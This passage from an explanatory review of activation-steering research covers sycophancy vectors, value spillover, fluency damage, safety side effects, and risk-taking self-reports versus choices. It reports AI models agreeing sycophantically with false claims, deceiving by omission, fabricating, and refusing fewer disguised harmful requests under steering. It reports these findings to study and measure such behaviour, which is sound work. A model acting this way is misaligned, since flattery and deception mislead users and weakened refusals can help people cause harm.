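In all three models, steering a behaviour changed that behaviour more than it changed the others. But for the two kinds of agreement, this experiment is much weaker evidence than it looks. The models knew every answer, so before steering they accepted nearly all the true claims (genuine agreement) and almost none of the false ones (sycophantic agreement). Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore steered genuine agreement down and sycophantic agreement up, the only directions in which they could move.

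Suppose both vectors were the same vector for agreeing with anything. Adding it would make the model accept more false claims, but its acceptance of true ones, already at the maximum, couldn't rise. Subtracting it would make the model reject true claims, but its acceptance of false ones, already near zero, could barely fall. Both results would look highly selective. The praise results are more convincing because a praise vector could have made the model accept false claims or reject true ones.

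A harder test avoids much of this problem. It uses 2,451 prompts based on common misconceptions and doesn't check what the model knew. Without steering, 49.8% of Qwen3 30B's replies agreed with misinformation and 6.2% agreed with true claims. The table shows how steering changed these rates, in percentage points.

| Vector and strength | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement, −32 | −4.5 | −0.2 |
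| Sycophantic agreement, +32 | +2.9 | +0.1 |
| Genuine agreement, −32 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Genuine agreement, +32 | +0.9 | +2.9 |
| Praise, −32 or +32 | +0.2 | 0.0 |

Adding the genuine-agreement vector raised the genuine-agreement score by 2.9 points, which shows the score had room to rise. Adding the sycophancy vector raised it by only 0.1. If both were the same vector for general agreement, each would have raised both the sycophancy and genuine-agreement scores, so this is the study's best evidence that the two vectors have different effects.

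The effects are small, though. Subtracting the sycophancy vector removed less than a tenth of the sycophantic agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues report selectivity ratios of 4.5 for the sycophancy vector and 2.9 for the genuine-agreement vector. Both side effects were below one percentage point, and they counted each as one point, so the ratios equal the target effects in percentage points.

They also tested conversations in which a user keeps pressing a false belief for several turns, using vectors built from labelled replies to that benchmark. Steering toward sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine-agreement vector. The two vectors were much closer on the number of times the model changed its position, at 0.14 and 0.10. How much the vectors' effects differ therefore depends partly on the measure, as it did in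 the invented matrix.

### Why might the two studies disagree?

Buchan's vector affected both kinds of agreement, while Vennemeyer and colleagues' vectors apparently affected each kind separately. The studies differed in several ways, and no one has tested the differences one at a time, so the explanations that follow are hypotheses.

The studies differ most obviously in which replies they compared to build their vectors. Buchan compared all disagreement with all agreement, so his vector had to include whatever agreeing replies have in common. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared sycophantic agreement with replies that lacked it, including genuine agreement. That should remove from their vector some of what the two kinds of agreement share.

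It needn't remove all of it. Suppose a model's activations have one component for agreeing with the user and another, equally large and perpendicular to it, for the user's claim being false. With equal numbers of the four possible kinds of reply, the vectors come out as

sycophantic agreement: (1, 1) − average of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) = (⅔, ⅔)

genuine agreement: (1, 0) − average of (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0) = (⅔, −⅔).

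These vectors are perpendicular, but both push the model equally hard toward agreement. This matters because Vennemeyer and colleagues rely partly on geometry. In Qwen3 30B, the cosine similarity of the two agreement directions fell from about 0.99 in the early layers to 0.07 by layer 25. Steering also stayed selective after they removed the other behaviours' directions from each vector. But in the example above, the cosine is 0, so removing one vector's direction from the other would change nothing, even though they share a component. The geometry is compatible with both full separation and a common push toward "yes".

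A contrast that subtracts twice would cancel the shared part:

v = [agree with false − disagree with false] − [agree with true − disagree with true].

Such a vector might change how often the model says false things to anyone, rather than how much it defers to users, because the model says something false in exactly the two cases with a plus sign.

The layer could matter too. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that early layers distinguish agreement from disagreement but barely distinguish the two kinds of agreement, and that selective steering first appears around layer 20 in Qwen3 30B. Buchan steered at layer 8 of 32, which is probably too early for the distinction. But he also found that the vector was non-specific at layer 16 and had almost no effect at layer 24, so moving to a later layer doesn't seem to be enough if the contrast stays the same.

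The choice of model is a less likely explanation, because Vennemeyer and colleagues got selective steering in Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of Buchan's model. Buchan's model, however, was compressed to 4-bit numbers. He also tried Mistral 7B, but the vector lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little for a useful test of specificity.

Finally, the two studies may have measured different things. Buchan's model was sycophantic mostly about matters of taste, such as tea versus coffee, and hardly ever accepted false statements about established facts. Vennemeyer and colleagues' main experiment used only questions with a correct answer. The internal processes that lead a model to agree with a user's taste in drinks might be quite different from those that lead it to accept that 18 − 12 = 5.

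The difference in topic also complicates Buchan's geometric result. He found that the activation subspaces for sycophantic and factual agreement were less similar (0.15) than subspaces from random splits of the same activations (0.32), but that the steering vector overlapped about equally with the sycophantic and factual subspaces. He infers that the model represents the distinction but that steering with this vector can't make use of it. But the subspaces might differ because of topic, since one set of activations came mainly from replies about pets, drinks and seasons, and the other from replies about the Earth, vaccines and evolution.

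An experiment could separate these explanations by building both kinds of vector in the same model, at an early and a late layer, and testing each on questions of taste and questions of fact.

### Which traits should move together?

Effects off the diagonal need not all be zero, because related traits should sometimes change together. If steering really makes a model care less about pleasing the user, the model might also praise less, and a vector that left praise untouched could be suspiciously narrow. But a researcher can use this argument to excuse any side effect after seeing it. A useful theory therefore has to specify in advance which traits will change, in which direction and by roughly how much.

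Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, took such a prediction from Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. The theory arranges values in a circle, with compatible ones such as benevolence and universalism close together and conflicting ones such as self-direction and conformity far apart. With 20 values, neighbours are 18° apart, so the predicted similarity of two values that are k steps apart is

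cos(k × 18°).

This gives 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. Abootorabi and colleagues steered toward each value in turn and measured how often the model chose the answer that matched each of the others, which produced 380 changes off the diagonal. To remove the effects of vectors that are strong in general and of values that are easy to shift, they subtracted row and column averages:

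T_res[a, b] = T[a, b] − average of row a − average of column b + overall average.

They compared four methods, including CAA, that derive vectors from differences in activations with three that optimize a vector directly for the desired output. All had similar success on the value they targeted. In Qwen3.5 9B, the rank correlation between closeness on the circle and average spillover ranged from 0.33 to 0.83 for the first group and from 0.08 to 0.20 for the optimized vectors. In Llama 3.1 8B, it ranged from 0.43 to 0.99 for the first group and was negative for the optimized vectors. Methods with similar success on their target can therefore have very different effects on related traits, which an evaluation that tests only the targeted value would miss.

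The similarities between the vectors themselves also matched the circle, with a rank correlation of 0.46 for CAA. Some of this correlation probably came from overlapping examples, because the source data could label one argument with several values. When Abootorabi and colleagues favoured examples with a single label, the correlation dropped to 0.32. The correlation was only 0.24 in the instruction-tuned version of the model, which is closer to what most people use. Their p-values, some below 10⁻¹³, are too small because they were calculated as if the 190 similarities among 20 vectors were independent.

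Subtracting the averages can also hide the kind of non-specific effect that Buchan was looking for. If a vector raised all the other values by 20 points, the subtraction would remove that shift entirely. A researcher who uses this correction should report the original matrix alongside the corrected one.

In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) compared a matrix of steering effects with data from people. The data were 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires covering 16 subscales, such as loneliness, life satisfaction and empathic concern. A model read a student's answers to one questionnaire and filled in the others. For each subscale, Hsu and colleagues fitted a direction in Llama 8B Instruct's activations that predicted the students' scores. They then steered along each direction and recorded how the model's expected answer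 changed on all 16 subscales.

With row and column averages removed, the matrix correlated at 0.28 with the pattern of correlations among the students (p = 0.009). The significance test shuffles the labels of whole subscales, so it doesn't wrongly treat the matrix entries as independent. With directions built by contrast, much as in CAA, the correlation was 0.14 and not significant (p = 0.216). That version covered only the nine subscales with sufficiently reliable directions, which leaves 36 pairs instead of 120, so the two results may not really differ.

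Even the significant result is hard to interpret, because the students' scores went into both the fitted directions and the pattern used to check them. If lonely students in the sample also reported more negative emotions, the fitted directions for the two subscales would tend to be similar, and so would the effects of steering along them. The contrastive directions, which didn't use the students' scores, matched the pattern less closely. Hsu and colleagues call the experiment exploratory, and a separate run on the same model gave a weaker result. Their test also compares only off-diagonal entries, so it doesn't show whether steering affected its target most.

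Correlations between traits in people are a doubtful guide to what steering should do. Loneliness and low life satisfaction, for example, may go together because illness causes both, in which case reducing loneliness alone wouldn't improve satisfaction. To predict the effects of steering, we need a theory of how changing one trait affects another. Schwartz's theory comes closer to such a theory because it concerns which values a person can pursue together.

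Sycophancy has no equivalent of Schwartz's circle, but we can easily predict that a model that has become less sycophantic should still accept claims it knows to be true. For praise, the researcher has to choose a hypothesis. If she thinks praise and sycophantic agreement both come from a tendency to please, she might predict that praise will fall by at least a quarter as much as agreement. If she accepts Vennemeyer and colleagues' view that the two behaviours are separate, she should predict almost no change in praise.

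The researcher also needs enough data to show that any side effect is small, not just that she failed to find one. With the expert prompt, Buchan's model accepted 93.3% of true statements after steering, or about 28 out of 30. If the replies were independent, the true drop could be from about 1 to 22 percentage points. If a steered model accepted all of 100 different true statements, she could be 95% confident that it would reject no more than about 3% of similar ones.

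## What happened to fluency, ability and safety?

Steering can damage a model in ways that look like improvement. A model that can no longer follow the question will also stop flattering the person who asked it, and one whose replies shrink to a few garbled words will lie less often.

Any trait score needs a count of invalid replies beside it, because steering can lower the score just by garbling replies. Suppose a model flatters the user in 60 of 100 replies. After steering, 30 replies are gibberish, and the model flatters the user in 42 of the other 70. Its sycophancy rate has dropped from 60% to 42%, but among the readable replies it is still 60%. Leaving out the gibberish doesn't fully solve the problem, because steering may garble some kinds of reply more than others. Without the damage, the model might have flattered the user in none of those 30 replies or all of them, so its rate could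 have been anywhere from 42% to 72%. With only two invalid replies, the range would be two points wide and would hardly matter.

### Counting the invalid replies

Whether a trait appears to rise or fall can depend on how unusable replies are counted. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), an unsteered model deceived by omission 49.7% of the time. Steering with one vector at strength −1.5, meant to suppress deception, raised the measured rate to 75.4%. But the share of usable replies seems to have dropped from 100% to 56%. If the 75.4% covers only usable replies, the model deceived in about 42% of all replies, less than without steering. Depending on how many of the unusable replies would have been deceptive, the rate could be anywhere from 42% to 86%.

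*Look Before You Steer* (2026) counts a reply as invalid if it has fewer than five tokens, repeats one token more than 15 times in a row, or is extremely improbable under the unsteered model. At one layer, about 24% of the replies were invalid. Rules like these are easy to apply consistently, but they don't suit every trait. In a test of sycophancy, the length rule would reject a plain "No", which may be the right answer.

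*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) builds the check into the score itself. For steering that is meant to suppress a behaviour, the score is the average over all replies of

(1 − M) × Q,

where M measures whether the reply shows the behaviour and Q whether it is coherent. A garbled reply earns nothing, even though it doesn't show the behaviour. In the example above, 40 of the unsteered replies were coherent and free of flattery, compared with 28 of the steered ones, so the score would drop from 0.40 to 0.28. The plain sycophancy rate had made the same intervention look like a success.

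Goyal and Daumé (2026) point out in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that a model can get a high fluency score by replying "I cannot answer", so they measured fluency on neutral requests that a model has no reason to refuse.

Other damage shows up only in long replies, so a multiple-choice test, which ends after one token, would miss it. Raj let steered models write up to 4,096 tokens. Llama 3.1 never finished its replies to 7 of 24 prompts when steered away from refusal, and to 5 of 24 when steered toward hallucination. Raj left these prompts out of the comparison for that model, so its free-text scores cover only the prompts on which every version finished.

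### One strength or a whole curve?

A low trait score can mean that steering was too weak or far too strong. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes these cases by reporting, at each of five strengths, how many replies were harmful, how many were coherent and how many were both. At strength 1, all 313 replies were coherent and only one was harmful. Strong steering also produced few replies that were both harmful and coherent, but there the reason was that the output had degenerated into repeated symbols or nearly empty text.

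Testing a single strength can also lead to the wrong conclusion about whether steering raises or lowers the rate of a behavior. The deception study measured how often the model made something up, again with steering meant to suppress deception. The table gives this percentage for two vectors and the range for six random directions.

| Steering | None | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector built from prompts | 6.2 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 9.1 |
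| Vector built from replies | 6.2 | 2.3 | 20.4 | 35.8 |
| Random directions | 6.2 | 4.5 to 7.0 | 4.1 to 10.5 | 3.1 to 11.8 |

At a strength of −0.5, both vectors reduced fabrication more than any of the random directions did, but at −1.5, the vector built from replies made fabrication almost six times as common as it was without steering. A study that tested only one of these strengths would have missed either the reduction or the increase.

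In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits and sycophancy to talking like a pirate or Marie Curie. An AI judge scored each reply from 0 to 100 for relevance to the question and for coherence. Steered replies averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence. Two models that were simply told to adopt the behaviour averaged 78.6 and 82.4 for relevance, and about 88 for coherence. The steered averages cover all trials, including strengths up to 20, so they probably include many settings that nobody would choose in practice.

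The trait scores from the same study look much better. Steering averaged 90.8 on personality traits and 71.3 on misaligned behaviours such as deception, slightly above prompting the same model (87.9 and 69.4). For public figures, steering scored only 51.4, against 89.1 for prompting. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can amplify a tendency the model already has but can't supply knowledge, such as the facts of Marie Curie's life.

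Some of the high scores may also be due to steering damaging the model. Hallucination had one of the largest gains, more than 60 points over prompting, and a model that can no longer follow the question may well make things up. The judge was also told to penalize hallucinations when scoring relevance, so a low relevance score for this trait is partly a sign that steering worked.

### Do stronger traits always cost more?

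*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of steering's benefits and drawbacks. It tests 19 activation-steering methods, two prompting methods and two fine-tuning methods on two Gemma 2 models, using a suite of 15 metrics called SteerScope. One metric measures how strongly a reply expresses a requested concept, on the same 0-to-2 scale as AxBench. Eleven others measure side effects, including changes in fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and the refusal of harmless requests.

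Yang and colleagues combined the side effects by dividing each loss by the range of its scale and averaging the eleven results. Any activation steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than the better of the two prompting methods also had a larger average side effect. For methods with adjustable strength, concept expression and the average side effect generally rose together. Heyman and Vandeputte's method, applied at every layer, raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with average losses of 0.11 and 0.12.

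The next table shows part of this trade-off for the smaller model. Difference-in-means is the method in the comparison most similar to CAA. All changes are in points on 0-to-2 scales, first for English prompts and then averaged across Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96, 1.03 | 0.11, 0.20 | 0.01, 0.02 |
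| Heyman and Vandeputte's method | 1.31, 1.34 | 0.48, 0.58 | 0.07, 0.05 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.31, 0.31 | 0.27, 0.61 | 0.26, 0.58 |

In English, difference-in-means raised concept expression, but relevance and fluency each fell by nearly as much. In the other languages, concept expression rose by the same amount as in English, but relevance and fluency fell by more than twice as much. Someone who looked only at the concept score would see the effect carry over perfectly to new languages, as a changed disposition should.

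Most of SteerScope's concepts are not dispositions, though. A model that has to bring up an unrelated subject will naturally drift from the question, while a less sycophantic model has no reason to, so the trade-off could be milder for sycophancy. But the prompted model had to bring up the same subjects and lost only 0.11 points of relevance in English, so most of the loss under steering was avoidable.

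Weak steering sometimes raised scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, as a side effect. The gains disappeared or became losses when Yang and colleagues reversed the vector. That suggests the vectors were interacting with particular abilities, since a purely generic disturbance should have about the same effect in both directions.

### Setting a budget for damage

Raj treats the choice of strength as a problem with a budget. First, Raj chose the layer at which steering changed the behaviour most. The strength then had to satisfy a limit on how much ability the model could lose, measured by MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a situation). For each test k, let L_k be the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy. A strength is allowed if

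min L_k ≥ −ε,

where ε is the budget: 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Among the allowed strengths, Raj picked the one with the largest effect on the behaviour, froze it, and tested it on new questions. A setting survived if the behaviour still changed in the intended direction and all three abilities stayed within the budget.

There were 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction:

| Budget | Settings with some steering allowed | Kept the intended effect | Stayed within budget | Survived |
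|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | not reported | not reported | 43 (76.8%) |

At the 1-point budget, the behaviour almost always still changed on the new questions, and most failures came from lost ability. Some of those failures may be due to the size of the tests. Suppose steering changes whether 5% of 1,500 answers are correct, with as many getting better as getting worse. Overall accuracy is unchanged, but the confidence interval still reaches about 1.1 points below zero, so the setting fails. A setting can also pass the first time partly by luck and then fail on new questions. Raj acknowledges that the low survival rate may be partly due to cautious confidence bounds.

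A budget protects only the abilities it covers. At the 3-point settings, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell by 10.2 points on average, though Raj used only 64 problems and the drop was clear in just 14 of the 56 settings. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%, with larger increases under stronger steering. The protected tests compare prepared answers, while GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution under steering, which gives small disturbances more chances to add up.

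The same settings had uneven effects in free text. A judge scored replies to 24 prompts per behaviour from 0 to 4:

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Hallucination rose by the same amount whichever way Raj steered, as it would if steering itself made the models invent things. Nobody checked this judge against human ratings, so small differences may not mean much.

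### Changes in other safety-related behaviour

Tests of knowledge and reasoning may miss most of steering's side effects. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) applied five steering methods to three models, with aims such as reducing hallucination or bias, and measured the effects on 18 datasets. The largest changes were in social behaviours, including sycophancy and encouraging users to prolong a conversation, and in moral and political judgements. Reasoning changed by less than 2 points on average.

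Some of the changes were hard to predict. Steering against hallucination moved one model's political answers up to 28% to the left and another's up to 25% to the right. This doesn't look like general damage, which should have weakened the models' answers without giving them a new slant.

Siu and colleagues normally rejected any setting that shifted the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by a KL divergence of more than 0.1. Without this limit, steering against refusal or hallucination often had more than twice the side effects. Large side effects remained even with the limit.

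Comparing vectors is a poor substitute for measuring these effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) steered three models and measured 67 behaviours. The similarity between two vectors explained at most 23% of the effect that steering one behaviour had on the other. The effects were also often asymmetric. For example, steering A could strengthen B while steering B weakened A. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't capture this.

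### Three kinds of specificity

Goyal and Daumé divide the question of what else steering changed into three parts. General specificity means steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means it preserves behaviours closely related to the target. Dual-stance testing checks this when the target is sycophancy. Robust specificity means steering still preserves those related behaviours in unfamiliar or adversarial conditions.

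Researchers steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. General abilities mostly held up, and the models still refused most openly harmful requests, but steering made all four less likely to refuse disguised harmful requests. Most of the steering vectors would have seemed safe if the researchers had tested only general abilities and openly harmful requests.

In their second experiment, Goyal and Daumé steered models to rely on a supplied text when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. In Llama 8B, the share of answers that followed the text rose from 35% to between 52% and 57%, depending on the method. With no text, accuracy stayed close to its original 49%. They then supplied a text on a related subject that didn't answer the question, such as one about the 1996 basketball champions for a question about 1994. Accuracy fell from 46% to between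 21% and 25%.

The vectors had apparently made the model rely more on whatever text it was given, relevant or not. This disposition differs from faithfulness to good evidence, and only the third test revealed it. For sycophancy, an equivalent test would check whether the model still accepts true claims when the user is rude, or when the conversation is unlike those used to build the vector.

### Is one number for side effects enough?

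An average makes methods easier to compare, but it treats very different harms as interchangeable. SteerScope's average loss of 0.11 could mean that all eleven measures fell by 11% of their range, or that two fell by 60% and the rest didn't change.

Improvements can hide losses too. If steering makes a model refuse 20 percentage points more of all requests, it complies with fewer harmful ones and wrongly refuses more harmless ones. The two changes cancel in SteerScope's average. Siu and colleagues avoid this by squaring each change:

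side effects = √[(1/n) Σ (steered score − unsteered score)²].

In the refusal example this gives 20 points. But squaring also counts improvements as side effects, so a vector that made a model more honest in several ways would look worse than one that affected a single behaviour. Raj's budget instead uses the worst result, so gains on one test can't offset losses on another.

Yang and colleagues checked whether their conclusion depended on weighting the measures equally. In more than 99.8% of a million random sets of weights, no other method beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. When the weights favoured only a few measures, this held in 89% of sets for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. The composite is therefore a reasonable basis for comparing prompting with the other methods, but it is much less useful for working out what a vector changed, because each side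 effect suggests a different explanation. The methods ranked quite differently on wrongful refusals, for instance, than on most of the other measures.

### What intact fluency rules out

If a steered model still writes well and solves problems, damage is an unlikely explanation for its lower sycophancy score, but the other explanations remain. Suppose a researcher starts with a 40% chance that the main cause is less deference, 30% that it is a habit of saying "no", 10% a colder tone and 20% damage. Ruling out damage raises the first three to 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. Less deference has become more likely, but it is still only a third more likely than the habit of saying "no", as it was before.

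## Do self-reports and actual choices change together?

Steering can leave a model fluent and capable but change only how it describes itself. A model that has become more cautious should say that it avoids risks and also place smaller bets. Convergent validity, applied to an intervention, means that if one disposition underlies several indicators, changing it should move them all in the directions that theory predicts.

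The measurement model makes the prediction more exact. If steering changes only the disposition ξ, by an amount Δξ, then indicator j changes by

Δx_j = λ_j Δξ.

For a choice and a self-report, it follows that

Δx_choice / Δx_report = λ_choice / λ_report.

Every vector that works through the disposition should give the same ratio of change in self-reports to change in choices, however the researcher built it, because the size of the change in the disposition cancels out. The loadings can differ, since a card game may be a less sensitive indicator of caution than a questionnaire. In that case, every vector should move the questionnaire more. But if one vector moves only self-reports and another moves only choices, a single disposition can't explain both results.

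### Why two questionnaires aren't enough

If a researcher compares two questionnaires, their results might agree just because both are questionnaires. Psychologists call this common-method variance, meaning variation in scores that comes from how they are collected. For example, if steering makes a model favour high numbers, the model will rate itself higher on both.

To cancel out a habit of agreeing, questionnaire designers reverse some items, so that a cautious person agrees with "I avoid danger" and disagrees with "I seek danger". Reversed items don't help if steering leads the model to play an adventurous character, because such a model will answer both items consistently and may still bet as cautiously as before. The remedy, as in the multitrait-multimethod matrix, is to add a different method, such as a task in which the model has to make a choice.

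### Personas change self-descriptions more than behaviour

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared models' questionnaire answers with their choices, though they used prompts instead of steering. They gave 12 chat models personality questionnaires and several tasks adapted from psychology. Only about 24% of the associations between a self-reported trait and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

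They then told the models to adopt a personality. An agreeable persona should make a model more sycophantic, and a self-controlled one should make it take fewer risks. They measured sycophancy with moral dilemmas that had no correct answer. The model answered once on its own and again after a user had expressed the opposite opinion.

The analysis measured how well each score predicted whether the model had been given a persona. When self-reported agreeableness was one standard deviation higher, the odds that the model had been given an agreeable persona were 37 to 81 times as high, depending on how the prompt expressed the persona. The same increase in sycophantic behaviour changed the odds by a factor of 0.95 to 1.38. Questionnaire scores also predicted the self-controlled persona well, but risk-taking didn't predict it under any of the three prompting styles.

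The multipliers aren't strictly comparable, because the self-report analysis used six trait scores at once and the behavioural analysis used one. Persona prompts also make the questionnaire too easy. Han and colleagues built them from keywords for each trait, so a model could score as agreeable by repeating its prompt, whereas steering adds no text to repeat.

### Nine ways to build a risk-taking vector

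Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured two kinds of choice and two kinds of self-report:

- In the Columbia Card Task, the model learns how many of 32 face-down cards are loss cards and how much it can win or lose. It then says how many cards it would turn over.
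- In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a balloon earns money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point. The model says how many times it would pump.
- DOSPERT is a questionnaire about 30 risky activities, such as betting a day's income on horse races. The model rates how likely it would be to do each one.
- The Big Five Inventory has 44 statements about personality, none of which mentions risk. The score measures how closely the answers match the profile of people who take more risks, who tend to be outgoing and open to experience but less conscientious, agreeable and anxious.

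They built the vectors in nine ways, which fall into four groups:

- Two methods used instructions for a task, such as "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible", contrasted with instructions to be cautious.
- Two used the model's own choices. They contrasted its activations on card boards where it tended to turn over many cards with those on boards where it tended to turn over few, and did the same for balloons.
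- Three used descriptions of risk-takers, such as someone who "seeks thrills and adventure".
- Two used Big Five profiles, which describe a risk-taker's personality without mentioning risk.

Kocielnik and colleagues gave the model questionnaires and tasks in separate prompts, applying the same vector at the same layers. They computed each score from the probabilities of the possible answers, so sampling added no noise. They took the difference in score between steering toward risk and steering away from it, then divided it by the standard deviation of that difference for eight random directions per model. An effect counted if it went the intended way and was more than 3.5 of these standard deviations from the average for the random directions.

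The table shows how many cells passed, where a cell is one method tested on one model with one task or questionnaire. It also gives median effects in the same standard deviations.

| Vectors built from | Choices: cells passed | Choices: median effect | Self-reports: cells passed | Self-reports: median effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 24 of 32 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
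| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | not reported | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers and Big Five profiles | 0 of 40 | 0.7 and 0.4 | 31 of 40 | 6.6 and 8.9 |

Luo and colleagues' work on sycophancy showed that random directions are easy to beat, so the trait vectors' failure to beat them on choices is more informative than their success on self-reports. Stronger steering didn't help, as the trait vectors' average effect on choices stayed between 0.0 and 1.3 at strengths from 0.5 to 8. Some vectors meant to increase risk-taking made the Qwen model more cautious with cards.

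These results don't show the constant ratio we would expect if a single disposition drove both self-reports and choices. In raw log-odds, the vectors built from choices moved choices 13.5 times as much as self-reports, while the trait vectors moved choices only 0.06 times as much as self-reports. The two ratios differ by a factor of more than 200, which is too large a difference for the choice of scale to explain. Kocielnik and colleagues could also move self-reports and choices in opposite directions.

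The vectors built from choices didn't capture a general willingness to take risks either. Their effect on the other task was only 7% as large as their effect on the task they were built from. One built from balloon choices raised the balloon score by 1.63 but the card score by only 0.03.

A possible reason is that the vector represents how good a board is instead of how much the model likes risk. The card boards differ in how many loss cards they contain and how much a card can win, and the model probably turns over more cards on boards with better odds. Steering with such a vector would make the model turn over more cards without changing how it describes itself or how it behaves in the balloon task.

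### Removing wording and quantity cues from a vector

The vectors built from task instructions look like the exception, because they moved both choices and self-reports. But an instruction to flip as many cards as possible is also an instruction to give a large number. Kocielnik and colleagues tested how much of the effect came from such cues by removing them from the vectors:

1. They wrote pairs of texts that differ in a cue but not in their attitude to risk. One pair was "Always choose a large number" and "Always choose a small number", followed by neutral questions such as how many copies to print. Other pairs varied the names of the objects in the task, the rating format, or agreement with questionnaire items. There were 12 sets of contrasts in all.
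2. For each set, they took the difference between the average activations, just as CAA does. This gave 12 cue directions at each layer.
3. They replaced these with perpendicular directions of length 1, q₁ to q₁₂, that span the same space. Without this step, they would have subtracted the overlap between two cues twice.
4. They subtracted whatever part of the steering vector lay along these directions: v′ = v − Σ (v·qᵢ)qᵢ.
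5. They steered with v′ and divided its effect by that of the original vector.

For example, if v is (3, 4) and the only cue direction is (1, 0), then v′ is (0, 4). If the whole effect came from the first component, steering with v′ would do nothing.

The task-instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on choices (95% confidence interval 18% to 47%), though a different averaging method gives 14%. The remaining effect never passed the test against random directions, even at a strength of 8. The vectors built from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect, so large numbers don't explain most of it.

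Most of the loss came from removing quantity cues, and removing the rating-format cue caused none. A vector for "turn over many cards", built from text that doesn't mention risk, moved the card score by 2.9, compared with 1.9 for the "take maximum risks" vector.

This procedure may remove too much, though. In the card task, taking a risk means turning over many cards, so a direction for "many cards" could contain part of a real disposition to take risks. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that the cues may express part of the intended policy. It would help to reverse the task, for instance by asking the model how many cards to leave face down. A vector for risk-taking should lower that number, while a vector for large numbers should raise it.

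Steering with the cue directions also revealed common-method variance in the questionnaires, meaning that scores partly reflect how a model responds to the question format. Steering toward large quantities moved the Big Five score about as much as some of the vectors built from descriptions of risk-takers. Only 16 of the inventory's 44 items are reverse-scored, so a habit of giving high ratings probably doesn't cancel out completely. After Kocielnik and colleagues removed all 12 cues from the vectors, the effects on self-reports were still about two thirds of their original size, so such habits don't fully explain those effects.

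Similar wording could also produce agreement. One vector came from clauses based on DOSPERT's kinds of risk, yet it changed the Big Five score more than the DOSPERT score. Its source texts began "Act as if you're someone who", which resembles the Big Five inventory's "I see myself as someone who". But removing that opening changed the scores on both questionnaires together, which counts against this explanation.

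### A concept that doesn't affect the wager

In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) found a similar gap between how a model describes a situation and what it chooses. They studied a pattern in human gambling and investing, where people tend to take more risks after a loss on paper, such as a fall in the price of a share they still own, and fewer after they settle, or realize, the loss.

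Walsh and Barkett built a direction in Gemma 3 4B's activations from 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether an outcome was open or settled. On 756 new pairs, the settled version lay further along this direction 91% of the time, so the activations contained the distinction.

Steering with this concept slightly changed how the model classified outcomes. At a strength of 100, the share it called "realized" rose from 14.0% to 19.8%, and at −100 it fell to 12.0%. The median change in wagers, which could range from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, was zero at every strength. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs with the direction added, but it also rose by 12 with the direction subtracted.

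Walsh and Barkett's study is weaker evidence than the risk-taking study. They tested one layer of one small model and steered only at the last token. For the classification test, they used a different version of the direction, and some prompts contained the instructions twice. Before steering, the model classified only 52% of cases correctly, barely better than chance.

Using wagers as the indicator has a more basic problem. Before steering, Walsh and Barkett tested 25 models with prompts alone, and the combined results didn't follow the human pattern, because realized losses increased the models' wagers. If realizing a loss doesn't affect a model's wagers the way it affects people's, even a perfect vector for the concept might not change those wagers as predicted.

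### No common disposition, a poor vector or a poor test?

The simplest reading of the risk-taking results is that these models have no single disposition to take risks. Directions that change choices are nearly perpendicular to directions that change self-reports. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed what the choice vectors and self-report vectors had in common, the effects stayed at 92% to 102% of their original size. The poor transfer between the card and balloon tasks also supports this reading, and common-method variance can't explain it because neither task is a questionnaire.

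But the trait vectors may have missed a disposition that exists. Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models the source texts as prompts. The descriptions of thrill-seekers, risk-takers and Big Five profiles moved choices in the intended direction in all 12 combinations of text and model, though usually much less than they moved self-reports. The steering vectors reproduced little of this effect. Even at a strength of 8, the thrill-seeking vector had 21% of the corresponding prompt's effect on self-reports and 7% of the prompt's effect on choices. But a prompt can act as a direct instruction, so its effect doesn't prove that a common disposition exists.

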